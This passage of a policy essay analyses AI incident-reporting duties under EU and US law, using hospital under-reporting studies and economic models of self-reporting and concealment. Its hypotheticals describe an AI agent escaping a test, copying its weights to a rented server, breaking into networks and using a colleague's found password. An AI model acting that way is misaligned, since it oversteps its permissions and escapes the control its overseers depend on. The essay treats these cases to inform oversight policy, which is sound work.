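American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) supports this approach, calling mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up. That is a reasonable argument for beginning with reports, provided they contain substantive information.

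### The European rules

The EU's definition of an incident is much wider than the American one. Article 3 of the AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A single death qualifies, even if nobody lost control of the AI system.

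Article 55 applies to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. These providers must keep track of relevant information about serious incidents and report it, along with possible corrective measures, "without undue delay".

The Act leaves the details to a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, which most of the large American developers signed in 2025, though Meta refused. A signatory should send a first report within two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. It should update the AI Office at least every four weeks and send a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. Its reports should include the chain of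 events, a root cause analysis, any failure of the developer's own safeguards, and related patterns the developer has found, including data on near misses. So European regulators may hear about near misses, but mainly as background to an incident that has already caused harm.

The code has no criminal sanctions, and breaking it is not itself an offence. However, since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine these developers for intentional or negligent breaches of the Act, up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum is $600 million. The same maximum applies if a developer gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in answer to a formal request from the Commission. Because this covers incomplete answers, a regulator who has asked the right question need not prove that an omission made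 the rest of the answer misleading.

Article 73 applies to providers of high-risk systems, such as those used for hiring, credit scoring and sorting emergency patients by urgency. A provider must report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it, or sooner for deaths and the most serious disruption. It may send an incomplete first report, which reduces the pressure to wait for certainty. Until it has told the authorities, it must not alter the system in a way that would affect a later investigation of the causes. For high-risk medical devices, however, existing medical rules cover most incidents, and Article 73 adds only a duty to report breaches of fundamental rights.

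These rules have little effect yet, because an amendment in July 2026 postponed the Act's duties for high-risk AI. Those duties will apply to most listed uses from 2 December 2027 and to AI in products that are already regulated from 2 August 2028.

Most other countries that lack a frontier developer have weaker rules or have borrowed them from other fields. Schwab and colleagues mapped the rules of twenty such jurisdictions, counting the EU as one, in four areas that included incident reporting. Sixteen had provisions in at least three areas, but only 22% of the provisions were in binding law. Their reporting duties mostly come from existing regimes and fall on the firms those regimes already covered, such as platforms and supervised businesses that use AI. The company that built the model often has no duty to report. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026)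 used public information to assess 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

### When a false report is already a crime

An AI developer can commit a crime by lying to an American regulator, even though the AI statutes do not make this an offence. Section 1001 of the federal criminal code punishes anyone who knowingly and wilfully makes a materially false statement in a matter within the federal government's jurisdiction. The maximum sentence is usually five years in prison. The statement need not be made under oath. The law applies to individuals as well as companies, so an engineer who knowingly writes a false report could be guilty along with her employer.

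Section 1001 also covers concealing a material fact by a "trick, scheme, or device", but courts generally require prosecutors to show that the defendant had a legal duty to disclose the fact. A company that never files a report is therefore much harder to convict under it than one that files a false report.

Developers send their SB 53 and RAISE reports to state offices, so it is doubtful that Section 1001 applies. Federal courts have sometimes applied it to statements made only to a state. In *United States v. Wright* (1993), an appeal court upheld the prosecution of a man over false water-quality data sent to Oklahoma officials, because the federal Environmental Protection Agency kept authority over the state's programme. In *United States v. Facchini* (1989), a different appeal court, whose territory includes California, ruled for people accused of lying to Oregon's unemployment office,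 because the lies were too loosely connected to any federal agency's powers. An AI incident report to California looks more like the Oregon case, since the state runs the scheme on its own authority.

This could change without a new criminal law. SB 53 lets California accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting standard in place of its own, and New York's law has a similar provision. If a developer reported to a federal agency under either provision, a knowing lie in the report would clearly fall under Section 1001.

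Another federal offence, Section 1519, covers the records behind the report. Altering, concealing or falsifying a record with the intent to obstruct a federal matter carries up to 20 years in prison, even if no investigation has started. For example, if an AI agent broke into another company's network, the FBI could investigate because hacking is a federal crime. An engineer who edited the agent's logs to mislead future investigators could be guilty even if her employer planned to report the incident only to California.

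State law covers much of what remains. In New York it is a crime to offer a public office a written instrument for its records knowing that it contains false information, and "written instrument" includes computer data. The offence is a misdemeanour, or a felony with up to four years in prison if the person meant to defraud the state. California makes it a felony to file a false instrument knowingly in a public office, and one of its appeal courts applied this to false fishing records in *People v. Powers* (2004). A prosecutor would have to persuade a court that an AI incident report is also an "instrument", but that seems plausible. Both AI statutes preserve duties under other laws, so a developer could face prosecution as well as a civil fine.

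An AI-specific false-information offence would therefore add less in the United States than it might seem, because someone who knowingly writes a false number in a report to a state already risks prosecution. The new offence would remove the doubts about jurisdiction and instruments, and it could cover reckless statements or misleading omissions, which the general laws handle badly. Existing law has a larger gap for developers that report nothing.

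### California's argument about perjury

In 2024, a year before it passed SB 53, California considered a bill, SB 1047, that would have made AI developers certify under penalty of perjury that they were complying with the bill's safety requirements. Perjury in California carries up to four years in prison.

The start-up investor Y Combinator and other opponents warned that the bill could send developers to jail for failing to predict how people would misuse their models. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote it, replied that perjury requires a deliberate lie, not an honest mistake about a model's safety. In August 2024 he replaced the perjury provision with civil penalties, arguing that these were enough to deter lying to the government. The governor vetoed the bill anyway, for other reasons.

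Wiener was right that perjury does not cover honest mistakes, and an honest belief that a statement is true is a defence in California. But California also treats an unqualified statement that a person does not know to be true as equivalent to one that the person knows to be false. That rule gives an executive some reason to be nervous about signing an unqualified assurance about a system that nobody fully understands, so the opponents' worry had some basis. A lawyer would tell her to fill the assurance with qualifications.

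This objection applies much more to predictions than to incident reports. It is hard for a company to swear that its model will not help anyone build a weapon, but it can check its logs to see whether its agent ran on an outside server for six hours, and if it doesn't yet know, it can write that. So the defeat of the perjury clause in SB 1047 is fairly weak evidence about whether a narrower offence, limited to known facts about a past incident, would be workable. The defeat probably does matter politically, because the same senator then wrote SB 53 with civil penalties only.

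### Staying silent within the law

Take the earlier example of the AI agent that escapes an internal test and copies itself to a rented server. The developer's lawyer checks the incident against California's four categories. The agent copied the model's weights outside the company and the developer lost control of the model, but neither event killed or injured anyone. There was also no catastrophic harm.

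The remaining possible ground for reporting is deception. If the agent got out through a badly configured network and never hid what it was doing, it may not have deceived anyone. If it did hide its actions, the exception applies if the test was designed to provoke this. Otherwise, someone who works for the developer still has to judge whether the escape showed a "materially increased" catastrophic risk. The lawyer can conclude in good faith that the company has nothing to report. The same conclusion would probably cover most of the 2026 cases in which models broke into outside systems during tests without injuring anyone.

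The company then files nothing, so neither the ban on false statements nor the general criminal laws against false filings apply. Replacing the $1 million fine with a prison sentence would not change this.

The developer could still violate another part of SB 53. Large developers must send the state summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, normally every three months. If the next summary describes the company's containment measures as effective and leaves out the escape, it may well be misleading about how the company manages catastrophic risk. But the duty covers only assessments the developer has made, so a cautious company could reduce its legal risk by assessing less.

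In Europe, the code of practice specifically mentions models that copy their own weights out of a developer's control, and sets a five-day deadline for reporting this. A signatory that took the code seriously would probably report the escape. It is doubtful whether the Act itself would require a report, because its definition of a serious incident depends on harm, and Article 2 exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market.

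Some cases with real victims also fall outside the American definition. The $25.6 million fraud that Wei and Heim mention caused about a fortieth of the property damage needed to count as a catastrophic risk. The Belgian man died after an AI system encouraged him to end his life, but a chatbot that gives terrible advice is not obviously out of its developer's control. In the EU, his death could count as a serious incident if the chatbot's answers led to it, even indirectly. If thieves steal a frontier model's weights without hurting anyone, the developer has no duty to report the theft under California's SB 53, even though the model could end up with people who will remove its safeguards.

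Small harms can also add up without becoming reportable. If criminals use one model for 4,000 separate frauds of $300,000 each, the total is $1.2 billion, but no single incident comes close to the threshold. Schwab and colleagues note that Gomez and colleagues also found that neither SB 53 nor the EU Act has a way to combine related incidents that are individually too small to report.

Harsher penalties could make narrow definitions a worse problem. American courts have traditionally resolved real doubt about the meaning of a criminal law in the defendant's favour, and "materially increased catastrophic risk" leaves plenty of doubt. Legislators who want a crime to withstand legal challenge also tend to define it tightly, which would encourage them to drop the vaguer categories where near misses belong. A criminal failure-to-report offence would be easiest to defend if the duty to report were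 triggered by an event that staff can recognise without a legal opinion, such as any unauthorised copy of a model's weights leaving the developer's systems.

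## Where incident reports are lost before anyone decides to hide them

Even a clear legal duty to report has no effect until someone notices an incident and recognises that the duty covers it. Most research on this comes from hospitals, where outsiders can check patients' files for harm that staff never reported. This research suggests that most unreported incidents are lost before a manager or lawyer has anything to conceal.

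An incident has to get through six steps to become an honest report. Take a hospital patient who bleeds badly after too large a dose of a blood-thinning drug:

1. The incident happens. Even this can be hard to pin down, because some harm, such as a blood clot, builds up over days with no single moment to report.
2. Someone notices. Nobody at the hospital will if the bleeding starts after the patient has gone home.
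3. Someone recognises it as reportable. A nurse who thinks of bleeding as a normal side effect will treat the patient and move on.
4. Someone passes it upward. The nurse may run out of time, assume that a colleague has filed a report, or fear blame.
5. The organisation decides to report it to the authorities. Managers may misread the rules, or they may understand them and keep quiet.
6. The report is complete. The hospital may report the bleeding and leave out the dose.

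A failure-to-report offence applies most directly to an organisation's decision about whether to report, and a false-information offence applies most directly to what the report contains. Neither offence directly changes which incidents a nurse notices on a night shift.

### Comparing reports with patients' files

Some of the best measurements of how many incidents go unrecorded come from the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG). Its physicians reviewed the files of a national sample of 780 hospital patients from October 2008, all on Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for people over 65. They found 302 events in which care had harmed a patient. Investigators then asked the hospitals whether their own incident systems contained these events. *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012) reports that the hospitals answered for 293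 events and had captured 40 of them (14%), including only 2 of the 18 that ended in death or permanent disability.

This study counted a report as missing if the event was not in the hospital's own system, even if nobody could have prevented the harm and no law required a report. HHS OIG's *Few Adverse Events in Hospitals Were Reported to State Adverse Event Reporting* (2012) used a narrower test, counting only events that a state required hospitals to report. Hospitals had reported 3 of 35 such events. For 31 of the other 32, they had no record that staff had recognised an event. Some of these patients had needed life-sustaining treatment, so staff clearly knew something was wrong, but they apparently did not consider it an incident. If a penalty had forced every hospital to report whatever was in its own system, the total would have risen from 3 to 4.

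The sample is small, and 22 of the 35 events happened in Pennsylvania, which required reports of even minor harm. HHS OIG also acknowledged that some hospitals may have held back records because they worried about liability. A missing record looks the same whether a nurse failed to recognise an incident or decided not to write it down.

HHS OIG repeated the exercise with patients discharged in October 2018. According to its report, *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, hospitals missed about half of the harm events, often because they defined harm narrowly. Investigators could not tell whether hospitals had captured another 16%, according to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*. That leaves about 35% confirmed as captured, up from 14% in the earlier study, though the later study also counted events captured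 by surveillance systems other than incident reports.

The same sample contains the best evidence that incidents also go unreported after a hospital knows about them. Of the 94 events that hospitals had captured, federal or state rules required them to report 15 to an outside body. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025) records that they reported 5. Some of the unreported events were infections, and hospitals that do not routinely report these can lose 1% of their Medicare payments. When investigators asked about the missing reports of infections, hospitals either wrongly believed that the cases did not qualify or could not say whether they had reported them. One hospital said that a patient had arrived with an infection that in fact developed more than three days after admission, which may have been an honest mistake but also favoured the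 hospital.

Nursing homes failed to report 43% of falls that caused a major injury and put the resident in hospital, according to HHS OIG's *Adverse Events* page. It is hard to believe that nobody noticed falls this serious, so poor recognition probably doesn't explain all the missing reports.

### Other ways of counting

Researchers using a "trigger tool" search patients' records for clues, such as an abnormal blood test, and then check whether care caused harm. Rutberg, Borgstedt Risberg and colleagues (2014), in *Characterisations of adverse events detected in a university hospital*, used this method on 960 randomly chosen records from one Swedish hospital over four years. They found 271 harmful events, of which the hospital's voluntary reporting system contained 17 (6.3%). For a fifth of the patients affected, the harm was discovered only after they had left the hospital.

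Staff at that hospital did file reports, 24,834 of them over the same period. But many were about near misses and other problems, and few matched the harm in the files. If the sample was typical, there were about 36,000 harmful events among comparable admissions, so someone comparing only the two totals might wrongly conclude that the hospital was catching more than two-thirds of these events. A regulator that judged an AI developer by how many reports it filed could make the same mistake.

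Christiaans-Dingelhoff, Smits and colleagues (2011), in *To what extent are adverse events found in patient records reported*, looked for reports of 498 harmful events found in patient records from 14 Dutch hospitals. Staff had reported 10 of them. Adding patients' complaints and legal claims brought the total to 18, or 3.6%. The true figure may be a little higher, because the researchers could not match anonymous reports to patients.

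For drug side effects, a missing report usually means one that never reached an outside monitoring system. Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions*, reviewed 37 studies in which researchers searched intensively for side effects, then checked what share of them doctors and hospitals had reported. In the median study, 94% had gone unreported. Many of these side effects were minor or already well known, but for specific serious reactions the median was still 85%. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of 674 episodes of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a reaction in which large areas of skin die and peel away. The national monitoring programme had received reports of only 4% of them.

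None of these figures is exact. *Variation in detected adverse events using trigger tools* (Eggenschwiler, Rutjes and colleagues, 2022) reports that estimates of how often hospitals harm patients vary widely, so the number of missing reports must be uncertain too. But nearly all the studies found that most harm went unreported, even though they used different methods in different countries.

Even when staff file a report, it may not be much use. *Quality review of an adverse incident reporting system and root cause analysis* covered 81 surgical incidents that staff at a Scottish hospital had put in the most serious category. Vital information was missing from 31 of the reports, and 12 described the incident poorly.

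### Why people say they do not report

In the 2012 study, HHS OIG asked hospital administrators why staff had not reported each event. For 62% of all events, administrators thought staff had not seen them as reportable, for example because nobody had made an obvious error or because the harm was an expected side effect. Another 25% were of a kind that staff usually reported, and administrators suspected that staff had been short of time or had assumed someone else would report them. If staff had reported all of these, the share of events captured would have risen from 14% to 38%.

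*Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) reviews 65 studies that asked clinicians why they do not report drug side effects.

| Reason | Share of studies that mention it | Average share of respondents who gave it, where reported |
|---|---|---|
| Not knowing what to report, or how | 86% | 38% |
| Lack of time, effort or interest | 85% | 33% |
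| Belief that serious side effects are already known | 46% | 29% |
| Fear of looking foolish over a mere suspicion | 45% | 27% |
| Doubt that anyone could prove the drug was the cause | 34% | 34% |
| No form available | 34% | 37% |
| Fear of a lawsuit | 29% | 20% |
| Belief that they had no duty to report | 18% | 21% |
| No feedback on earlier reports | 9% | 29% |

Fear of a lawsuit is one reason clinicians don't report incidents, but it isn't one of the main ones. Lack of feedback may matter more than its low ranking suggests. Few studies mention it, but in those that do, a fair number of clinicians gave it as a reason.

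Fear probably deters people more from reporting their own mistakes than from reporting drug side effects, which can happen without anyone having done anything wrong. In *Analysis of Patient Safety Incident reporting system*, a survey of South African critical-care nurses, 35 had never used their unit's system. Of these, 17 gave fear as the reason, 10 the lack of any reaction to reports, and 8 a lack of time. *Systematic review of patient safety incident reporting practices in maternity care* also lists workplaces that penalise staff for reporting as a major deterrent. Schemes that protect staff who report are meant to reduce this fear.

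People may not give their real reasons for failing to report. Someone who was frightened can safely say "I didn't think it counted", and someone who couldn't be bothered can say "I was too busy". The administrators in the HHS OIG study were guessing about other people's motives and had their own reasons to prefer an innocent explanation. Response rates were as low as 16% in the drug studies that gave them, and none of the 65 studies described the people who did not answer.

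What staff did is better evidence. In the 2012 sample, they reported only 1 of 17 events involving catheters, such as infections. HHS OIG wrote that they reported every patient fall, though its later memo lists one in Indiana that they missed. Falls can embarrass a hospital and lead to lawsuits just as infections can, but they are sudden and obvious, and hospitals often train staff to report them. If fear were the main reason for silence, staff probably would not have reported so many of the falls.

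### How much a penalty on the decision can change

The following example uses invented numbers to show how many of 1,000 incidents remain after each step, with the share that gets through in brackets. In the middle column, a criminal penalty raises the share of known incidents that organisations report from 60% to 90% and changes nothing else. In the last column, there is no penalty, but staff notice and recognise more incidents.

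| Step | Starting point | Penalty changes only the decision | Better noticing and recognition only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident happens | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Someone notices | 500 (50%) | 500 (50%) | 700 (70%) |
| Someone recognises it | 200 (40%) | 200 (40%) | 420 (60%) |
| Someone passes it upward | 150 (75%) | 150 (75%) | 315 (75%) |
| Organisation reports it | 90 (60%) | 135 (90%) | 189 (60%) |
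| Report is complete | 72 (80%) | 108 (80%) | 151 (80%) |

The penalty increases the number of complete reports by about half, which is a worthwhile gain. But the authorities still receive complete reports on only about 11% of incidents, up from 7%. Even if organisations reported every incident they knew about, the figure would be 12%.

The gain could also disappear if lawyers remove the substance from the reports. If only 55% of the 135 reports were complete, 74 would be, almost the same number as before.

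The effect of a penalty depends heavily on how often organisations already report what they know. In the 2012 state data, hospitals had passed on 3 of the 4 reportable events in their own systems, so a perfectly effective penalty would have raised the number of reports by a third. In the 2025 data they had passed on 5 of 15, so it would have tripled the number. Both samples are tiny, and it isn't clear which AI developers would resemble.

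Averages like these also give every incident equal weight. The incidents a company would most like to hide may well be the ones its executives already know about, such as the theft of a model's weights. A penalty that barely changed the total number of reports could still get some of the most important incidents reported.

### The same steps inside an AI developer

An AI developer has an advantage over a hospital because its systems can record everything an agent does. But someone still has to find the incident in the logs. Suppose a developer's agents carry out two million tasks a day and exceed their limits in two of them. An automated monitor that wrongly flags one harmless task in a thousand would raise about 2,000 false alarms a day. Reviewers would have to dismiss roughly a thousand false alarms for each real incident, and could easily dismiss a real incident by mistake.

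A monitor that a developer built to catch misuse by customers may not cover research experiments and internal tests, where staff try out the newest models. In 2026 some developers at first missed incidents involving their own models.

Engineers probably find it harder than nurses to recognise an incident, because software goes wrong all the time. Suppose an AI agent can't open a database, finds a colleague's password in an old file and uses it. The engineer who spots this changes the password and files a bug report headed "tighten permissions". If the same thing happens during a safety evaluation, the evaluators record it as a test result. If the security team finds it, they open a security ticket. All three descriptions are reasonable, but the person responsible for reporting incidents may not read any of them. Hospitals have a similar problem. Of the 40 events that HHS OIG traced, staff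 had entered 11 in specialised departmental systems, whose entries the central safety team generally couldn't see straight away.

Developers can miss harm that appears only at a customer's premises, just as hospitals can miss harm that appears after a patient goes home. If a hospital's AI system ranks patients with sepsis too low, the developer's servers record ordinary-looking scores. The hospital sees the deaths but may blame the disease. Neither can recognise the incident unless someone compares the two sets of records.

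Developers can miss all of this without breaking a reporting law. For example, if nobody connects the bug report to New York's definition of an incident, the company may never think its 72-hour deadline has started.

### What the AI incident databases miss

Nobody seems to have compared a developer's logs with its incident reports, as HHS OIG did with patients' files, and the public databases are a poor substitute. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, examined two of them and submitted an incident to each to see how the process worked. Both relied on voluntary reports and offered no incentive to report. Four named people had submitted about half of the 657 incidents in the AI Incident Database, and the Guardian was the most common source of its reports. The two databases shared only six data fields, so they are hard to combine.

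Driverless cars allow a rough check, because California requires companies that test them on public roads to report collisions within ten days. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the state's figures with the AI Incident Database for January 2019 to February 2025. The state recorded up to 22 collisions a month, while the database never had more than 4 incidents in any month. The two series barely moved together, with a correlation of 0.12 (1 would be a perfect correlation), and allowing for reporting delays raised it only to 0.2.

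The comparison isn't exact, because the database also covers cars outside California and the state's figures include bumps too minor for newspapers to mention. The state's figures also come from the companies. But the companies face penalties for not reporting, and a collision is easy to recognise, so California's rule avoids much of the trouble that hospitals have with reporting infections.

Abraham and colleagues found that the monthly number of incidents in the database was roughly flat while the rate per mile seemed to fall, though the decline was not statistically significant. For most AI systems, nobody publishes an equivalent of miles driven, so if reports doubled in the year after a criminal duty came into force, outsiders would struggle to tell whether developers had become more honest or had run twice as many agents.

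### Whether a penalty could improve detection

A penalty on the organisation might also improve the early steps. Managers decide how much to spend on monitoring, whether it covers internal use and whether engineers get a clear list of what to report. If the company risks a conviction, its managers have a reason to provide good monitoring and a clear list, even though the law places no duty on the engineers who use them.

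Hospitals show that spending of this kind can work. In the 2012 study, routine safety checks had uncovered 16 of the 40 reported events. By 2018, according to Fierce Healthcare, reviews of medical records had flagged 54% of the harm that hospitals captured. BenefitsPRO (2025) notes that government and hospital investment in patient safety has probably helped hospitals capture more of the harm. This supports investment, but it is weak evidence for punishment, since nobody has shown that fear of a penalty led to the spending.

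A badly designed penalty could lead companies to learn of fewer incidents. If it is a crime to withhold an incident the company knows about, a developer with good monitoring that finds 40 possible incidents in a year could be prosecuted for wrongly deciding that two of them need no report, while one with poor monitoring finds none and commits no crime. Managers might also respond to the penalty by threatening their engineers, who would then tell them less.

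Legislators could avoid rewarding ignorance by making developers liable for incidents they should have found, while allowing a due diligence defence. An auditor could test that defence much as HHS OIG tested hospitals. It would draw a random sample of agent runs, including internal ones, have independent engineers search them for incidents, and check how many of those incidents the developer's own system had already captured. A developer that had captured only 14% would find it hard to argue that it had taken all reasonable steps.

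## When the threat of punishment makes reporting the cheaper choice

An audit of this kind deals with incidents that a developer fails to find. When executives already know about an incident, they must choose whether to report it. Economists have worked out when a purely self-interested company would do so. Few companies are purely self-interested, but the calculation gives a rough idea of how large a penalty must be if a regulator can rely on nothing else to make companies report.

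The standard model comes from Kaplow and Shavell's *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994). Someone who has done harm can report it and receive a fixed sanction, or stay silent and receive a larger one only if the authorities investigate. Someone indifferent to risk will report if the fixed sanction is no more than the larger one multiplied by the chance of receiving it. Some American laws already punish silence separately from the harm. Kaplow and Shavell mention hit-and-run laws, which generally make it a crime for a driver not to report an accident, and a federal law on hazardous substances, under which a company that fails to report a release risks fines or imprisonment on top of any penalty for the release.

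For an AI developer, the choice depends on three quantities:

- R is the cost of reporting, meaning everything the developer expects to lose by disclosing: fines, lawsuits, delay and reputation.
- p is the chance that a hidden incident comes out anyway.
- F is the concealment penalty, the extra punishment for hiding an incident on top of any liability for the incident itself.

A developer loses R if it reports an incident. If it hides the incident, it loses R + F with probability p and nothing otherwise. It therefore reports if R < p(R + F), or equivalently if F > R(1 − p)/p.

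Suppose reporting an incident would cost $50 million. The table shows how large the penalty for concealment must be for reporting to be cheaper, and how much smaller it could be if reporting cost only $5 million.

| Chance that a hidden incident comes out | Penalty needed if reporting costs $50 million | Penalty needed if reporting costs $5 million |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $450 million | $45 million |
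| 20% | $200 million | $20 million |
| 50% | $50 million | $5 million |
| 90% | $5.6 million | $0.56 million |

With a penalty of $1 million, the maximum in California, a developer facing a $50 million loss would report only if the chance of exposure were above about 98%.

### Raising the penalty, the chance of exposure or neither

Gary Becker, who founded the modern economics of crime, argued in 1968 that a state can save money by catching fewer offenders and punishing them more. Kaplow and Shavell's model has the same feature, since the best penalty for staying silent is the largest one the offender can pay. But a start-up may not have $450 million, and a judge may refuse to impose such a fine for hiding an incident that injured nobody. Doubling the chance of exposure from 10% to 20% cuts the necessary penalty by more than half. In research on ordinary crime, Daniel Nagin's *Deterrence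 in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) also found much better evidence that people respond to the chance of being caught than to the length of the sentence.

The law can make reporting cheaper without letting developers off lightly. If a developer hides an incident that would cost it $50 million if exposed, and there is a 10% chance of exposure and no penalty for concealment, it expects to lose $5 million. If the law instead set the cost of reporting at $5 million and the total cost of getting caught at $50 million, the developer would expect to lose $5 million either way. It would have as much reason as before to prevent incidents, and a slightly higher penalty for getting caught would make reporting the cheaper choice. Kaplow and Shavell prove that such a change is possible for any level of enforcement in their basic model. It also saves public money, because the authorities need not investigate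 people who have already confessed.

Leniency in exchange for reporting can remove only the costs that the law controls. A regulator can waive its own fine, but it can't stop customers from leaving. If a legislature waived compensation, the victims would bear the loss instead.

Even where governments offer discounts for disclosure, the discounts may be too small. In the model, the discount has to be at least as large as the chance of escaping punishment, so a company with a 90% chance needs 90% off. The US Justice Department can decline to prosecute a company that discloses its own crimes and meets all the department's conditions. According to McDermott's *What healthcare entities should know before self-disclosing*, a company that discloses in good faith but misses a condition, for example because prosecutors already knew, gets 50% to 75% off the fine. A company that never discloses can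 still get up to 50% off.

Suppose a company faces a $100 million fine and fears it will miss a condition. It would pay at least $25 million if it disclosed, and might pay $50 million if it stayed silent and cooperated once caught. Silence is therefore cheaper on average unless the chance of getting caught is at least 50%. Kaplow and Shavell likewise complained in 1994 that the reward for owning up was often modest even when punishment was far from certain.

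### Reporting part of the truth

The developer's third option is to file a thin report. Suppose it reports that an AI agent briefly left its test environment but omits that the agent used stolen passwords. The thin report costs $10 million. The omitted fact would cost another $40 million if it became known, and there is a 10% chance that it comes out despite the omission. The developer therefore expects to lose $14 million with the thin report, compared with $50 million with a full one.

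Penalising only silence doesn't fix this. Once the penalty exceeds $90 million, the thin report becomes cheaper than silence, but raising the penalty further never makes the full report the best choice. A regulator would see the number of reports rise and might think the law was working. To make the full report cheaper than the thin one, the law would also need a penalty of more than $360 million for the misleading omission.

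That figure falls sharply if the regulator follows up on reports. Even a thin report shows that something happened, and if follow-up questions gave the regulator a 50% chance of uncovering the rest, a penalty of just over $40 million would be enough.

### Deciding whether to look

The model can also show how strongly a duty to report known incidents discourages developers from looking for them. *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman, 1997) analysed this problem for crimes by employees. A company that monitors its staff deters some wrongdoing, but it also uncovers wrongdoing that would otherwise have stayed hidden, and it may be held liable for what it finds.

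In their example, five employees of an unmonitored company break the law, and the authorities have a one-in-five chance of detecting each offence, so the company expects to pay one fine. If the company monitors its employees, only three break the law, but the chance of detecting each offence rises to one in two. The company then expects to pay one and a half fines, plus the cost of monitoring. Not monitoring is therefore cheaper whatever the size of the fine, and raising the fine increases the difference.

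The same thing can happen with AI incidents. Suppose searching a set of agent runs costs a developer $1 million and has a 20% chance of finding an incident. If the developer doesn't search, any incident still has a 10% chance of surfacing, which would cost the developer $50 million. Finding an incident also lets the developer fix the fault before it causes a worse failure.

At $1 million per search and one find in five searches, each find costs $5 million. If the developer can keep its finds quiet without any extra penalty, searching is worthwhile when each find is worth more than that. If it must report every find, each one costs it a further $50 million, instead of the $5 million it would have expected to lose had it not looked. The $45 million difference, added to the $5 million spent on searching, means a find must now be worth more than $50 million. In general, with c for the cost of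 looking and q for the chance of finding something, the gain from a find must exceed c/q + (1 − p)R.

A concealment penalty that is too small may be worse than none. An $80 million penalty would not make this developer report, but it would raise the expected loss from finding an incident and hiding it to $13 million, compared with $5 million if the developer never looked. A find would have to be worth more than $13 million to justify the search, so the developer would search less.

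This is the main argument for making monitoring a duty in itself. Suppose a find is worth $10 million to the developer and the law makes it report every find. Searching then leaves the developer $8 million worse off on average. If an auditor checked half of all developers, a fine of just over $16 million for not searching would make searching the cheaper choice. That is far below the $450 million needed to make reporting the cheaper choice, and the auditor can impose the fine without waiting for a hidden incident to surface. Reducing the cost of reporting to $5 million would also make searching worthwhile, because a find would then need to be worth only $9.5 million.

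Arlen and Kraakman prefer large penalties that shrink, but not to zero, for companies that monitor, investigate and report. They would keep some penalty because a company that pays nothing for the harm it causes has too little reason to limit risky activities. Under such a rule, a developer with excellent monitoring would still pay something when its agent broke into a stranger's network, so it would have a reason to run fewer dangerous tests.

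Deciding what counts as good monitoring is difficult. Arlen and Kraakman expect courts to struggle most in industries that have no standard monitoring technology, which is roughly the case for AI agents. They think even a badly specified duty to monitor would produce some monitoring, whereas strict liability might produce none. But *Organizational Misconduct* argues that courts and agencies know too little about whether compliance programmes work, so companies adopt cosmetic ones that reduce their liability without reducing misconduct. For example, a developer could satisfy a weak auditor with a dashboard that nobody reads. An audit that samples agent runs would expose this, but a review of written procedures might not.

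Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, see a version of this danger in Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster. They cite research on the "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge, which let serious safety problems persist while companies followed formal procedures.

### What prison changes

When a company pays a fine, its shareholders bear the cost, though most of them had no part in the decision. *Crime and the Corporation* suggests that senior managers may be better people to penalise than shareholders. Prison punishes managers directly, because they can't insure against a sentence or have their employer serve it for them.

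Her calculation also differs from the company's. Suppose reporting an incident would cost the company $50 million but would cost her only $3 million, through a lost bonus and perhaps her job. Suppose also that a hidden incident has a 10% chance of coming out, and that if it did she would lose the $3 million anyway and certainly go to prison. She would then report if she dreaded prison more than losing another $27 million, as many executives would. A two-year sentence might therefore lead to reporting where a fine of hundreds of millions of dollars could not.

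But exposure doesn't guarantee a conviction. If prosecutors could prove her guilt in only one exposed case out of five, she would have to dread prison as much as losing $135 million for reporting to be the better choice. And if the offence requires knowledge or consent, she can reduce her risk further by making sure nobody tells her about incidents. She might ask staff to take "anything sensitive" to the lawyers first, or praise managers whose weekly reports contain no bad news.

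The law professor John Coffee, writing on Oxford Law Blogs (2021), argues that senior executives now generally face no serious legal threat for corporate misconduct. Unless an executive orders a crime, prosecutors can seldom prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt from hints and coded language. He proposes putting law-breaking companies on probation, with terms that fall heavily on senior management.

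A 1989 Californian law, which Arlen and Kraakman cite as an example of personal liability for managers who fail to report, defines the offence differently. It covers managers with "actual knowledge" of a serious concealed danger in a product or business practice, but defines this as having information that would convince a reasonable person that the danger exists. A manager who has read the logs therefore can't escape liability by claiming they didn't convince her, though she can if she never received them. The British rule that makes a named manager liable for not taking all reasonable steps comes closer to solving the problem of managers who aren't told, because ignorance is no defence if she could reasonably have arranged to be told.

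Kaplow and Shavell point out that threatening silent offenders with prison costs little when it works, since everyone reports and nobody goes to prison. They also note that if every guilty person reports, the only people left to punish for silence are innocent ones whom investigators have wrongly judged guilty. In reality some guilty people would still hide, but a developer that decides in good faith that an odd event was not a reportable incident also risks being wrongly punished. This is another reason to define reportable incidents clearly and to have competent investigators.

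### American polluters who turned themselves in

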